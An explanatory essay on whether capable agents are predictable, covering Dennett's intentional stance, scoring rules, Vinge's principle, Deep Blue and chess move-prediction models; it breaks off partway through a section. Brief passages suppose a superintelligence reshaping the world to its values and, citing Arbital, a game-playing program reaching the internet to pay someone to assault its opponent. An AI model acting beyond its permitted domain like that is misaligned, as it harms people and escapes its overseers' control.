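# Does rationality make capable agents predictable? Optimal action, equilibrium play and their limits

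## What can be predicted about an agent that chooses well

One way to predict what someone will do is to work out what they should do, given what they want and know, and assume they will do it. Economists use this method to predict the behavior of buyers and sellers, game theorists use it for players, and most people use it for their friends. It assumes that agents are rational only in the sense that they choose the action that best serves their goals, whatever those goals are. An agent can be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program.

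If that is how prediction works, better choosers ought to be easier to predict. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett predicts that if a thousand American mathematicians were asked what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. A few might mishear, answer wrongly on purpose or make a slip of the tongue. We can predict this without a theory of mathematicians' brains because they can multiply, they want to get the answer right, and there is only one right answer. Small children's answers would vary much more.

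But the forecaster has to be able to multiply too. If only mathematicians can solve a problem, their skill still makes them agree with one another, but an onlooker can't predict their answer. Arithmetic is also easier to predict because each problem has a single right answer and nobody gains by giving a surprising one. So whether skill makes an agent easier or harder to predict depends on the problem and on who is predicting. Here, an agent counts as capable if it reliably gets what it aims at in some domain, compared with a stated rival or predictor. The comparison is necessary because a good club chess player is capable compared with a beginner but not compared with a modern chess program.

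### The action, the strategy and the outcome

Suppose Ana drives from the same hotel to the same airport every morning and always takes the fastest route. At the first junction she can turn left for the bridge or right for the tunnel. Which is faster depends on the traffic, and on six mornings in ten it is the bridge. A passenger can try to forecast three things.

An action prediction names a particular choice, such as that a driver will turn left this morning. A strategy prediction gives the probability of each action, such as 60% left and 40% right. An outcome prediction names the result of her actions, such as that she will reach the airport within forty minutes. A passenger who has never seen a map of the city can be nearly certain of the outcome. After enough mornings, the same passenger can know the strategy exactly and will still get the action wrong four times in ten. An action can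 also be easier to predict than its outcome. If a man buys a lottery ticket every Friday, his neighbours can predict that he will buy one this Friday but not whether he will win.

The passenger sometimes predicts Ana's turns wrongly because she heard the traffic report and the passenger did not. Ana does nothing at random, so a passenger with a radio could predict her turns. If she instead tossed a weighted coin at the junction, a radio would not help, and no one could know more in advance than the 60/40 odds. Game theorists call a plan to randomize in this way a mixed strategy, and in some games it is the best a player can do. From the back seat, the passenger could not tell whether Ana was following the traffic report or tossing a coin.

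To study this sort of forecasting, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers. They tested their model separately on predicting the next turn, the whole route to a known destination, and the destination given only the first part of the route. They counted a route forecast as correct if it shared 90% of its distance with the route the driver took. Any forecast of behaviour involves a similar choice about how much detail to predict. "She will take the bridge" and "she will take the bridge in the left-hand lane at 50 miles an hour" describe the same action, but the first is much easier to get right. Two claims about predictability can therefore seem to conflict when they only differ in how much detail they require.

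### How to score a prediction

The simplest measure is top-guess accuracy, the share of times the forecaster's single guess at the agent's next action is correct. In chess, a common test case, researchers call it move-matching accuracy. It is easy to understand but ignores the forecaster's confidence, so a guess made with 51% confidence counts the same as one made with 99%.

Log loss uses the whole forecast. The forecaster states a probability for every possible action, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that went to the action the agent then took:

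$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{what happened})$$

A forecast of 100% on the right action costs nothing. A forecast of 1% on it costs 4.6. Here are two forecasters who have watched Ana turn left on six mornings in ten, with their average loss per morning:

- A puts 90% on left: $0.6 \times 0.105 + 0.4 \times 2.303 = 0.984$
- B puts 60% on left: $0.6 \times 0.511 + 0.4 \times 0.916 = 0.673$

Both have "left" as their top guess, so both score 60% for accuracy, but their log losses differ. Log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily, and A is overconfident enough to do worse than someone who knows nothing and puts 50% on each turn every day, which gives a log loss of 0.693.

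B has also done as well as anyone can without a radio. Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define as a rule under which forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by stating exactly the probabilities they believe. They also split the expected penalty into entropy, which remains when the forecast matches the true probabilities, and divergence, which is the extra penalty for a mismatch. For Ana's turns the entropy is 0.673, so B's divergence is zero and A's is 0.311.

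That split separates two reasons why an agent might be hard to predict. The divergence measures the forecaster's ignorance of the strategy, which a better forecaster can eliminate. The entropy measures the uncertainty that remains when the forecaster knows the strategy, given the information they have. If Ana's turns follow the traffic, traffic reports on the radio reduce the entropy to zero. If she tosses a coin, the reports don't help, and even a forecaster who predicts her strategy perfectly can make only mediocre predictions of her turns.

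Accuracy and log loss can rank forecasters differently. On 55,725 decisions at junctions, Ziebart and colleagues compared a method that looked at the roads a driver had just used with one that looked at the driver's destination. The first predicted 86.2% of turns correctly and the second 85.8%, but their average log scores were identical. Random guessing got 46.4%. Even two proper scoring rules can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this can happen even with unlimited data. A claim that one agent is "more predictable" than another therefore needs to specify the measure.

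### What choosing well means

Ana always knew which road was faster. Most choosers face uncertainty, and the standard account of choosing well under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. To get the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

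where $a$ is the action and $s$ runs over the ways the world might turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the idea with a walker who has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Put some numbers on it: a dry walk without the umbrella is worth 10, a walk with the umbrella is worth 8 in any weather (it is a nuisance to carry), and a soaking is worth 0. If the chance of rain is $r$, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of $10(1-r)$, which beats 8 only when $r$ is below 20%. An observer who knows the walker's utilities and her estimate of the rain can predict what she will do. Near 20%, a small error about either one flips the forecast.

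A walker's expectations don't affect the weather, but they can affect what other people do, so predicting choices that involve other people takes more vocabulary. Suppose Ana and Ben leave the same stadium for the same suburb, and each can take the bridge or the tunnel. Either route takes 20 minutes if they choose different ones and 30 if they choose the same one. A player's best response is the action or strategy that does best against what they expect the other players to do. If Ana expects Ben to take the bridge, her best response is the tunnel.

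A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others. Ana taking the tunnel and Ben taking the bridge is an equilibrium, because either of them would lose ten minutes by switching. The reverse is also an equilibrium. A forecaster who knows only that the players are rational can't be sure that they will play an equilibrium, or which one they will play.

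A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing the fact. Suppose an accident blocks the bridge, and Ana and Ben each learn of it from a private text message. Ana doesn't know that Ben knows, so she expects him to be stuck on the bridge and takes the tunnel, expecting it to be empty, but meets him there. If they had heard the news together over the stadium loudspeakers, each would have expected the other to consider the tunnel too and planned for that. They know about the accident in both cases, but what each knows about the other's knowledge changes which plan makes sense.

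### The intentional stance

In 1971 Dennett gave the classic account of prediction by assumed rationality, using a chess computer as his example. He described three ways to predict its moves. From the physical stance, one traces the electrical energy through the machine, which would work in principle but take an absurd amount of labour. From the design stance, one follows the program and assumes that the machine runs as built, but the best chess computers were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. The third way is to work out the best move and expect the machine to make it. Dennett called this the Intentional stance, and it assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is optimal.

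Dennett later set out the procedure in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981). The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what desires it ought to have. The predictor then expects it to act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. The thing need not have a mind in any deeper sense, and Dennett applied the procedure to clams, thermostats and apple trees.

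He also acknowledged that the recipe often cannot predict an exact action. A chess player's reply is predictable when it is forced, meaning one move is clearly best. Otherwise the stance only narrows a great many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones. It will not predict a stock trader's exact purchases, though it may support great confidence that the trader will not buy utilities today.

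One worry is that the method of treating a system as a rational agent works on anything. If we suppose that a lectern only wants to stay where it is, we predict its behaviour correctly every time. Dennett's answer was that treating the lectern as an agent adds nothing, because we already knew what it would do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar test into a formula. It scores the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a particular goal by the logarithm of the probability the hypothesis gives to the system's behaviour, then subtracts the score of a uniform random guess. In the paper's example, a mouse runs towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The hypothesis that it wants the cheese, with its level of skill fitted to its behaviour, scores −0.50 on average, and a coin-flip guess scores −0.69, a difference of 0.19. For a mouse that always runs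 towards the cheese, the difference is 0.69.

In that example, skill makes the mouse more predictable, provided the cheese is in one place and there is one way to get it. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69 on this measure, because reliable failure is as easy to forecast as reliable success once the forecaster knows about it.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that a number like this only shows how well a formal model fits a system, so it cannot be an objective measure of whether the system has goals. Dennett partly answered this in 1981, when he wrote that we are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it then predicts is a matter of fact. That seems like enough for someone who only wants forecasts. The objection is still a useful warning that the goal in such a forecast is the forecaster's hypothesis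 and may be wrong.

### What the predictor has to know

In Dennett's framing, a forecaster asks what would be most rational for the machine to do, given its goals, constraints and information. The forecaster also needs to know how capable the agent is.

To predict what a capable agent will choose, we first need to know its goal, because skill does not determine the goal. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that two minds that are extremely good at predicting the world will tend to make similar predictions, since there is only one world to check them against. Two minds that are extremely good at steering the world, however, may steer it toward quite different outcomes. Even a small difference in goals can reverse a forecast. Suppose Ana must choose between a tunnel and a bridge without a traffic report.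 The tunnel takes 30 minutes. The bridge takes 20, except that on one morning in five an accident makes it 60, for an average of 28. She should take the bridge if she wants the shortest average journey, but the tunnel if she only cares about catching a flight that closes in 40 minutes.

A predictor can just as easily be wrong about the agent's options and beliefs. A passenger who has not heard of a short cut cannot forecast that Ana will use it. The beliefs that matter include false ones and beliefs about the predictor. Dennett noted that his forecast of the computer's move might depend on whether it had information about his weakness for exchanging knights and bishops.

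A common model of an agent's skill, which MacDermott and colleagues use for the mouse, gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is the action's expected utility and $\beta$ is the level of skill. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese is worth −1, a mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time has a $\beta$ of about 0.69.

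When a forecast fails, it is often unclear whether the forecaster misjudged the agent's goals, knowledge or competence, or was wrong about the best action. Ziebart and colleagues cite an earlier study of 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers, of which only 35% were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. The drivers may have wanted something other than speed, such as an easy drive, known about roadworks that the planner did not, or simply navigated poorly. The planner may also have been wrong. When the same researchers asked four commercial mapping services for directions between one pair of places, they got three different routes. Dennett observed that people whose predictions fail first revise what they think the other person knew or wanted, and only later doubt that the person is rational. That is sensible, but it makes the assumption of rationality hard to refute from a few failed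 predictions.

A forecaster can have all four right and still fail because they can't work out the best choice. Dennett listed this among the ways his chess predictions could go wrong, since he might not be as good as the computer at finding the best move. Predicting the outcome takes much less calculation. In *True Believers*, he imagined a prediction contest between an ordinary Earthling and a Martian who can calculate the motion of every particle. Both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, telling her husband, who is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. Both predict that a car will stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian has to calculate that the car will brake at a junction five miles away, where it would otherwise hit another vehicle. The Earthling can make the same prediction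 without knowing about the junction.

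## Predicting that a stronger player wins without predicting its moves

A passenger who doesn't know the route can predict that a good driver will reach the airport, and the better the driver, the safer the prediction. The usual example is chess, particularly Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An amateur playing Deep Blue has little idea what it will play on move 20 but can be nearly certain that it will win.

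### Vinge's principle

The novelist Vernor Vinge ran into this difficulty when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. In a passage that opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, he recalls that the editor John Campbell rejected the story, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. To work out everything a smarter character would do, an author would have to be as smart as the character.

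Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalizes this to the claim that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

1. Suppose you could predict, in any position, the exact move Deep Blue would make.
2. Then in your own games you could ask what Deep Blue would play in your place, and play that.
3. You would then play as well as Deep Blue.
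4. You don't play as well as Deep Blue, so you can't predict all its moves.

IBM's programmers wanted a program that played better than they did, so they had to give up the ability to predict its moves.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents a version of this argument as a proof that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than every person. But the contradiction arises only if the person predicts all the decisions. Someone who guessed nine in ten of Deep Blue's moves and chose the tenth themselves could still lose every game, because one bad move is often enough to lose. The argument is therefore compatible with a high rate of correct guesses, and Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can do better than chance. How often strong chess players' moves can be guessed correctly has to be measured.

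Being the stronger player is not enough to predict a weaker player's moves exactly, because you would have to reproduce their mistakes, which takes an understanding of psychology more than of chess. An agent can also surprise us without being better than us. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a program that searches possibilities humans rarely explore, and so does unexpected things while being less competent overall.

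### What a belief in skill predicts

Suppose Kasparov plays a weaker grandmaster, Mr G. An amateur can only guess either man's next move by looking for the best move he can find himself, so he makes the same guess for both. But he believes Kasparov is the better player. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks what that belief leads him to expect, if it doesn't change any move he predicts.

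Yudkowsky's answer is that the amateur can predict how the game ends. The amateur expects the final position to be a win for Kasparov. A vast number of positions would fit that prediction, but a draw or a win for Mr G would count against it. The stronger he thinks Kasparov is compared with Mr G, the more probability he puts on a Kasparov win and the less on the other two results.

Chess organisations put a number on this with Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from past results. If one player's rating is $D$ points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

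$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players each expect 0.50. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 400 gives $1/(1+0.1) = 0.91$, and a lead of 800 gives $1/(1+0.01) = 0.99$. Nothing about the moves goes into the calculation.

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it is not the probability of winning. A player who averages 0.91 over 100 games might win 91 and lose 9, or win 82 and draw 18. The difference is large among strong players, who draw often, and a forecaster can't work out the mix of wins, draws and losses from the formula alone.

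A small advantage also predicts the winner of a long match much better than the result of each game in it. If there were no draws and the games were independent, a player with a 100-point rating lead would win a single game 64% of the time but a match of 101 games more than 99% of the time.

How confidently one could predict a Deep Blue win depended on the opponent. Kasparov won their first match, in 1996, by 4 games to 2, according to Horgan in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. In the 1997 rematch, Boyd writes, Kasparov won the first game, then Deep Blue won two and drew three, to win the match 3½ to 2½. By the Elo formula, the first score implies a lead of about 120 points for Kasparov and the second a lead of about 60 for Deep Blue, though six games are far too few to estimate either lead reliably. The amateur had good reason to be confident that Deep Blue would beat him, but no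 one had good reason to be confident that it would beat Kasparov in 1997.

### RandomBlue

A thought experiment by Yudkowsky shows that a confident forecast of the result is more than many weak forecasts of the moves added together. The opponent is Kasparov in his version and Deep Blue in Arbital's retelling.

Suppose you play chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, write down a probability for every legal move. Even a weak player can do this sensibly. You might put 30% on the obvious recapture and 1% on giving away the queen, and with practice the moves you label "10%" might come up about one time in ten. Now a second program, RandomBlue, replaces Deep Blue. On each turn it picks a move at random, using the probabilities you would have written down for Deep Blue in that position.

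Your forecast of RandomBlue's next move is identical to your forecast of Deep Blue's in every position, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

RandomBlue is a worse player than you are, as Yudkowsky (2008) points out about his original version in *Expected Creative Surprises*. You would play the best move you could see, but RandomBlue plays that move only as often as you expected Deep Blue to, and you weren't certain Deep Blue would. Suppose your forecasts put a total of 5% on blunders in each position. The probability that RandomBlue gets through 40 moves without a blunder is then $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%. Deep Blue also sometimes plays moves you gave 1%, but usually because they were better than you realised.

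The puzzle is that these beliefs look contradictory. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it:

$$P(m_1, \dots, m_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(m_t \mid m_1, \dots, m_{t-1})$$

The rules of chess determine who has won each complete game, so you could list all possible games, compute each one's probability, and add up the probabilities of the games you lose. Every move has the same probability against RandomBlue as against Deep Blue, so the totals must be the same. Someone who did the sum could not keep expecting to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, and would have to change their forecast of either the moves or the result.

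Nobody can compute the sum, because there are far too many possible games. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows all the consequences of their beliefs, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls logical omniscience. Human chess players know the rules without knowing most of what follows from them. They predict the result from their knowledge that Deep Blue searches for winning moves and is good at finding them.

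A safe with a three-digit code shows how this is possible. When the owner dials, you give each digit a 10% chance of being next, and you are almost sure that the safe will open. When a stranger dials at random, you give each digit the same 10%, but the chance that the safe opens is one in a thousand. You can predict the outcome but not the digits when the owner dials, because the owner knows the code and you don't. In chess nothing is hidden, and a person who knows the rules has all the information needed to find the winning moves. But finding them takes more computation than any human can do, so an amateur is in much the same position as someone who doesn't know the code.

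### Why a surprise is bad news from Deep Blue

You are in the middle of a game against Deep Blue when it leaves its queen where you can take it, a move you had given a probability of about 2%. You would happily take the queen if RandomBlue had made the move, but you are alarmed because Deep Blue made it.

Deep Blue estimates the chance of winning for each available move and plays the move with the highest estimate. If it sacrifices its queen, it rated the sacrifice above every other move, including the one you thought was best. If the sacrifice looked bad to you, either it is much better than you thought or Deep Blue has made a mistake.

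Put some numbers on it. Before the move, you think there is a 2% chance that the sacrifice works. Deep Blue will certainly play it if it works, and will play it by mistake one time in a thousand if it doesn't. After you see it, the probability that it works is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 1}{0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.001} \approx 0.95$$

RandomBlue plays the sacrifice about 2% of the time whether it works or not, so seeing the move gives you no evidence about whether it works, and the probability that it works stays at 2%.

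The inference depends heavily on the error rate. If Deep Blue made this kind of mistake one time in fifty instead of one in a thousand, the 95% would fall to about 50%. Kasparov may have underestimated this rate. Near the end of the first game in 1997, in a losing position, Deep Blue abandoned a move that would have prolonged the game and played a terrible one. Murray Campbell, one of the program's engineers, said in the radio story *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014) that a bug had made it play at random, and that he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic. His theory is that Kasparov then overestimated the machine and therefore resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn.

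Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov considered the theory ridiculous and said the odd move had no effect on him. But in Greengard's own account of the second game, Kasparov made the same kind of inference. Deep Blue avoided a trap that Kasparov expected any computer to fall into, and found a very strong move instead. When it later made a mistake that allowed a draw, Kasparov didn't look for the draw because he assumed the computer would not have allowed one. These are recollections from many years later, and nobody can check what Kasparov was thinking. In either account, though, he underestimated how often the program made mistakes.

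### Where the forecast fails

Predicting the result, like predicting an action, depends on knowing the agent's goal. A grandmaster who wants to encourage a child may try to lose, and the better he is, the more likely the child is to win without noticing anything odd.

A forecaster can try to infer an agent's goal from its record, by finding a simple description of what its past actions have brought about and expecting more of the same. This often works, but any record fits more than one goal. A professional who has won every game may have been playing for the prize money, and may lose the next one for a larger bribe. A forecaster can also list the plausible goals and predict a result for each. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested this for the far future because a superintelligence would arrange the world to suit its values. A short list of the values it might plausibly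 have would then give a short list of outcomes. This helps only to the extent that the list is short and contains the right value.

The domain also has to leave room for superior play. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. The person can work out the good moves too, so greater intelligence neither gives the player an advantage nor makes its moves harder to predict. According to Arbital, this holds only while the agent is confined to marking squares. A program that could reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent would have a much richer domain. Calling the game simple is therefore partly an assumption about what the agent can do outside it.

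Skill also has to be enough to overcome the starting position. Elo ratings come from games in which both sides start with the same pieces, so they are little help in predicting games in which one side starts with fewer. Even the strongest possible chess program, left with only a king, will lose to a beginner who has a king and queen and knows the basic checkmates, if it is the beginner's move and the queen is safe. A lone king can't checkmate anyone. With a smaller handicap, such as a missing knight, the result depends on how much material a given difference in skill is worth. The Elo formula doesn't contain that number, so someone has to measure it by playing such games.

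The agent's choices also have to affect the outcome. If a flood closes both the bridge and the tunnel, no driver will reach the airport on time, and a genius at roulette has no better chance on the next spin than anyone else. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, used this idea to forecast. Even if we can't foresee what a far more capable AI will do, we can use the laws of physics to rule out some results.

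A system doesn't need much intelligence for us to predict its result without predicting its actions. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that if a thermostat is set to 20°C, we can predict the temperature of the room without predicting when the heating will come on. Another pointed out that we can't calculate a pinball's path but know that it will end up in the hole at the bottom. The RandomBlue test separates the two cases. If you replace each bounce of the pinball with a random draw from your forecast of that bounce, the ball still ends up in the hole. If you replace the thermostat with a switch that turns the heating on and off at random, equally often on average, the room won't stay at 20°C through a cold night. Like Deep Blue, the thermostat chooses its actions by whether they lead to the result. The puzzle therefore comes from steering toward a goal, which a very simple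 device can do. Deep Blue differs from the thermostat in that the forecaster couldn't easily do the steering.

### The objection from unlimited time

A reader commenting on Arbital's entry objects that a person could predict Deep Blue exactly by carrying out its program with pencil and paper. Vinge's principle would then be false, or at most a statement about speed.

Deep Blue evaluated about 200 million possible moves a second. A person evaluating one a second would need more than six years to match one second of its calculation, and more than 1,100 years to match three minutes. The argument for the principle still holds despite the objection, since a person who finished the calculation before each move would play as well as Deep Blue.

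But the objection does show that the principle depends on what the agent and the forecaster can each compute in the time available. A weak player with a second copy of Deep Blue could predict many of its moves, and Arbital's statement accordingly includes the words "without machine aid". *Vingean Agency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Bob, who believes that Alice knows everything he knows and perhaps more. He can therefore narrow down what she will do only by thinking about what serves her goals. If Bob comes to understand more than Alice does, he can predict her actions directly and no longer needs to reason from her goals, though doing so can still save effort. In the post's example, how ants find food in a kitchen is well understood, but it is usually enough to know that they will find it.

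### Approving an agent whose actions you cannot foresee

Deep Blue's programmers had to decide whether to run it against Kasparov without knowing which moves it would make. They knew how it searched possible continuations, and concluded from this that it was trying to win and was good at it. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* is named for this kind of reasoning, in which one has to judge a thinking system without being able to predict its exact actions.

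The problem is harder when an agent has to judge a successor that it builds, or a future version of itself that has learned more. According to *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a paper by its researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, such an agent has to reason about its successor in abstract terms, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail it would already be as smart. The paper argues that expected utility theory fails to capture this. *Embedded Agency* explains that the theory assumes logical omniscience, so an agent who knows that its future self will act optimally can work out exactly what that self will do. People, by contrast, choose a driving route through a strange city in advance and trust themselves to handle each step when they get there.

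In formal work, the agent states what it expects of its successor as a general rule: *for every action*, the successor takes it only if it has proved that the action is acceptable. The agent never has to name the action. A theorem of mathematical logic then gets in the way. Let $S$ be the system of axioms and rules in which both agents write their proofs. Löb's theorem says that, for any statement $A$,

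$$\text{if } S \text{ proves } (\text{“}S \text{ proves } A\text{”} \rightarrow A), \text{ then } S \text{ proves } A$$

In other words, $S$ can prove "if $A$ is provable in $S$, then $A$ is true" only when it can already prove $A$. As Weaver (2013) explains in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the first agent may therefore know that its successor has proved in $S$ that an action is safe, but it can't conclude from this that the action is safe. To act on the claim, it would have to prove it for itself, which means doing the successor's thinking in advance.

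Adding trust doesn't solve the problem, because it can cause the opposite failure. *Embedded Agency* describes the procrastination paradox, in which an agent that trusts its future self without good reason puts a task off forever, always satisfied that it will do the task later. When that paper was published, the existing solutions covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a result above some threshold rather than the best one. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the same obstacle to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent once an agent can reason about its own reasoning, and proposes two weaker logics that avoid it.

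## How often the moves of strong chess players can be guessed

Under Vinge's principle, a player can't guess every move of a stronger player, but could still guess most of them. Chess is a good place to find out how many, because the free chess website Lichess publishes its games along with the players' ratings. By 2020, people had played more than a billion games there.

Greater skill could make a player's moves easier or harder to guess. Strong players find the best move more often, so they should agree more with one another and with a strong chess program. They also have deeper reasons for their moves, so a forecaster who can't follow those reasons should do worse.

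### The first large measurement

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often computers can predict the move a person will play. They drew 10,000 games from each of nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, on Lichess, where the average rating was 1525. They excluded the first ten half-moves of every game (five moves by each player), because players often memorise openings, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left. About 500,000 positions per band remained. A position usually offers at least twenty legal moves, so a random guess would usually have at most a one-in-twenty chance of being right.

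They first predicted that players would choose the same move as Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, which searches ahead through possible continuations. This method is Dennett's intentional stance, and its predictions were right for 33 to 41% of moves. The deepest search they tried, 15 half-moves ahead, did best. It matched players rated 1900 about five percentage points more often than players rated 1100, as expected if stronger players come closer to the best move.

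Limiting the chess program Stockfish to a shallow search makes it play worse, but didn't make it better at predicting weak players' moves. Every version matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves. A weakened program makes different mistakes from a human beginner. Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46% of players' moves.

The researchers then built Maia, which uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but learns from human games. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games from one rating band, and used the move each network rated most likely as its prediction, without letting it search ahead. The best version correctly predicted 52.9% of moves, and each version was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from. When the researchers let Maia search ahead a little, as chess engines do,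 its accuracy for players at this level fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Maia also predicted bad moves better than Leela did. A separate network predicted whether a player was about to blunder, meaning to play a move that cuts the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. It was right 71.7% of the time on a test in which half the moves were blunders. Some of the mistakes weaker players make seem regular enough for a model to learn.

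### Positions with one good move

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had Stockfish evaluate a position's best and second-best moves, then converted each evaluation into a chance of winning. As the gap between the two chances widened, every version of Maia and Leela they tested predicted the human move more accurately. They suggest that when a position has only one good move, that move is often obvious, such as recapturing a piece.

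This supports the idea that a single best action makes an agent predictable, but obvious recaptures require hardly any skill. If your opponent takes your queen and you can take theirs, a beginner and a grandmaster will usually both take it. Prediction accuracy also rose with the quality of the move played. Strong players choose good moves more often, which probably explains part of their predictability.

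Strong players might be more predictable because they respond better to the same positions, or because their games contain more positions with one good move. The researchers pooled all the rating bands when they measured the effect of the gap, so we can't tell which from their result.

### How often two engines agree

If skill alone led players to the same moves, the strongest engines should agree with each other. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured how often pairs of programs chose the same move in their test positions. Leela's ratings here are on its own internal scale, so they can't be compared with Lichess ratings.

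| Programs compared | Same move chosen |
|---|---|
| Stockfish at depths 9 and 11 | 74% |
| Stockfish at depths 11 and 15 | 69% |
| Stockfish at depths 1 and 15 | 45% |
| Leela 2700 and Leela 3200 | 62% |
| Leela 3200 and Stockfish at depth 15 | 47% |
| Leela 3200 and Maia 1900 | 63% |
| Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 | 65% |

The strongest Leela and the deepest Stockfish agreed on fewer than half of the moves. Leela agreed much more often with Maia 1900, which imitates club players but shares Leela's network design. In this table, similar design predicts agreement better than similar strength.

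The 47% may understate how often the two engines agree at full strength. The researchers don't say whether Leela searched ahead in these tests or used its network alone, and without search it plays much worse. Stockfish at that time also evaluated positions using rules human experts had written, while the current version uses a neural network.

The disagreement between two search depths of the same engine seems more robust. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, ran a later Stockfish at depths 14 and 21 on 89,692 positions from games by players rated above 2800. The two searches ranked the same move first in 67.8% of the positions, even though both were limited to the 16 moves that a model of human play rated most likely. Many positions offer several moves of almost equal value, and a deeper search can reorder them. So a forecaster who ran Stockfish at the wrong depth would get about three in ten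 of its moves wrong, but would still correctly predict that it beats nearly everyone.

A much weaker program can guess a strong one's moves at a similar rate. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on games that Leela had played against itself. In those games, Leela had used a network at least 25 times larger and searched about 600 positions before each move. Without any search, the small networks predicted the move that Leela's search favoured 57 to 59% of the time. The researchers point out that no network could get close to 100% on this test, because Leela's play against itself is partly random and many positions have several best moves.

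### Why strong players are consistent but hard to model

Monroe and colleagues also trained Maia-3, a successor to Maia that takes both players' ratings as input. On 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player has roughly three to eight minutes for the whole game, Maia-3 matched 57.1% of human moves. The original Maia models matched 51.6% of the moves in the same positions, and the best earlier system matched 55.9%.

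Those averages hide a difference between weak and strong players. To explain it, the researchers distinguish between uncertainty that no forecaster could remove and uncertainty that a better model would remove, much as log loss splits into entropy and divergence. They argue that weak players are simple to model but inconsistent, so accuracy levels off at around 50% however good the model is. Strong players are more consistent, but their more sophisticated play takes a better model to predict.

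Their evidence is that enlarging the network improved predictions several times as much for strong players as for weak ones. In a smaller version of the model, also showing the network the previous seven positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, mainly for weak players. They think the earlier positions contain clues about who is playing, which matter more when players differ more. This evidence is indirect, and measuring the ceiling directly would require giving the same player the same position many times and seeing how often the move changed.

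Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, also found that accuracy generally rose with both players' ratings, using a move-prediction model that takes a written description of the players. They also tested a Leela network that had not been trained on human games and received no information about the players. It matched 39% of moves in a sample of Lichess games and 48% in a sample of in-person tournament games. Tournament players are probably stronger than typical Lichess users, so this fits the idea that stronger players choose the engine's move more often. However, the two samples differ in other ways too, and both include openings.

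Maia-3's accuracy stops rising with player rating near the top. Carlson measured the largest version on rapid games, which are somewhat slower than blitz. It matched 52% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200, 55% at 1500 to 1800, 59% at 2100 to 2300 and 61% at 2500 to 2800, but only 58% above 2800. Monroe and colleagues also found that accuracy fell above about 2600, and left open whether the very best players are less predictable or the model is worse at predicting them. There is good reason to suspect the model, because they balanced its training data across bands of 100 rating points up to 2600 but put everyone above that into a single band. The training data therefore included few examples from the top and little information to distinguish a 2700 player from a 3200 player.

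### Adding an engine's opinion

Carlson tried to improve predictions of top players' moves by combining Maia-3 with Stockfish in a system called Matilda. Maia-3 first lists the 16 moves a human would most likely play. Stockfish then scores each move, and a small network trained on strong players' games uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities.

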